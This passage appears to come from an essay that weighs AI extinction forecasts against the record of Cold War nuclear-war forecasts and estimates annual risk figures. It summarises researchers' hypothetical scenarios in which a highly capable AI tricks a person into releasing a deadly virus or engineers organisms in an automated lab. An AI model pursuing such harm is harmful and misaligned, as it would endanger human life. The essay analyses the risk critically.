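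If an AI forecast is 10 percent, we would have put the chance at 5.5 percent (halfway between 10 and 1) before considering the Cold War, and at about 4.1 percent (0.34 × 10 + 0.66 × 1) afterwards. Even this modest reduction is justified only if AI researchers exaggerate in the same way as the American public did in 1983.

Hubinger's estimate implies an annual risk of roughly 1 percent, and the absence of nuclear war is even weaker evidence against risks that low. The Cold War record is stronger evidence against estimates like Williams's. If his condition holds, his estimate of 70 percent within three years implies an annual risk of about 33 percent. Forecasts of war that were nearly that confident did badly in the 1980s.

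The calm that followed may also have been a mistake, since the danger of a false alarm remained. Similarly, the two years when AI pessimists seemed to be losing the argument were not evidence that AI was safe.

The origin of a figure also doesn't settle whether it is true, and low estimates can have causes unrelated to the evidence too. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, academics became wary of speculation after failed promises about AI damaged the field's reputation. That caution might lead them to underrate a new danger.

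### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

By 1983, everyone knew that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, because two bombs had done so in 1945. People disagreed about whether leaders would use them, whereas with AI they disagree about whether the means of killing everyone could exist.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* sets out part of this dispute. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that the AI might create organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that the attempt would probably fail because every step must happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer,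 objects more generally that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt a confident forecast of extinction by virus. It is a weaker reason to doubt the overall risk, since Hinton thinks an AI could find "countless other ways". But a long list of possible methods doesn't show that any of them would work, so the dispute over how AI might kill everyone should make both very high and very low estimates less certain.

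AI capability is also changing much faster than the nuclear danger did. In April 2026 the best AI system succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The institute's experts expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If the risk grows with capability, safe years with weaker systems are little evidence that later years will be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. The chance of disaster would be 3 percent in the first five years and, if those passed safely, 71 percent in the next five. Better safety measures could instead make the risk fall.

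Finally, a nuclear war would probably have left survivors to check the forecasts, but human extinction would not. The dispute over whether people can learn from having survived therefore matters more for AI. People could still check forecasts of smaller events, such as an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.
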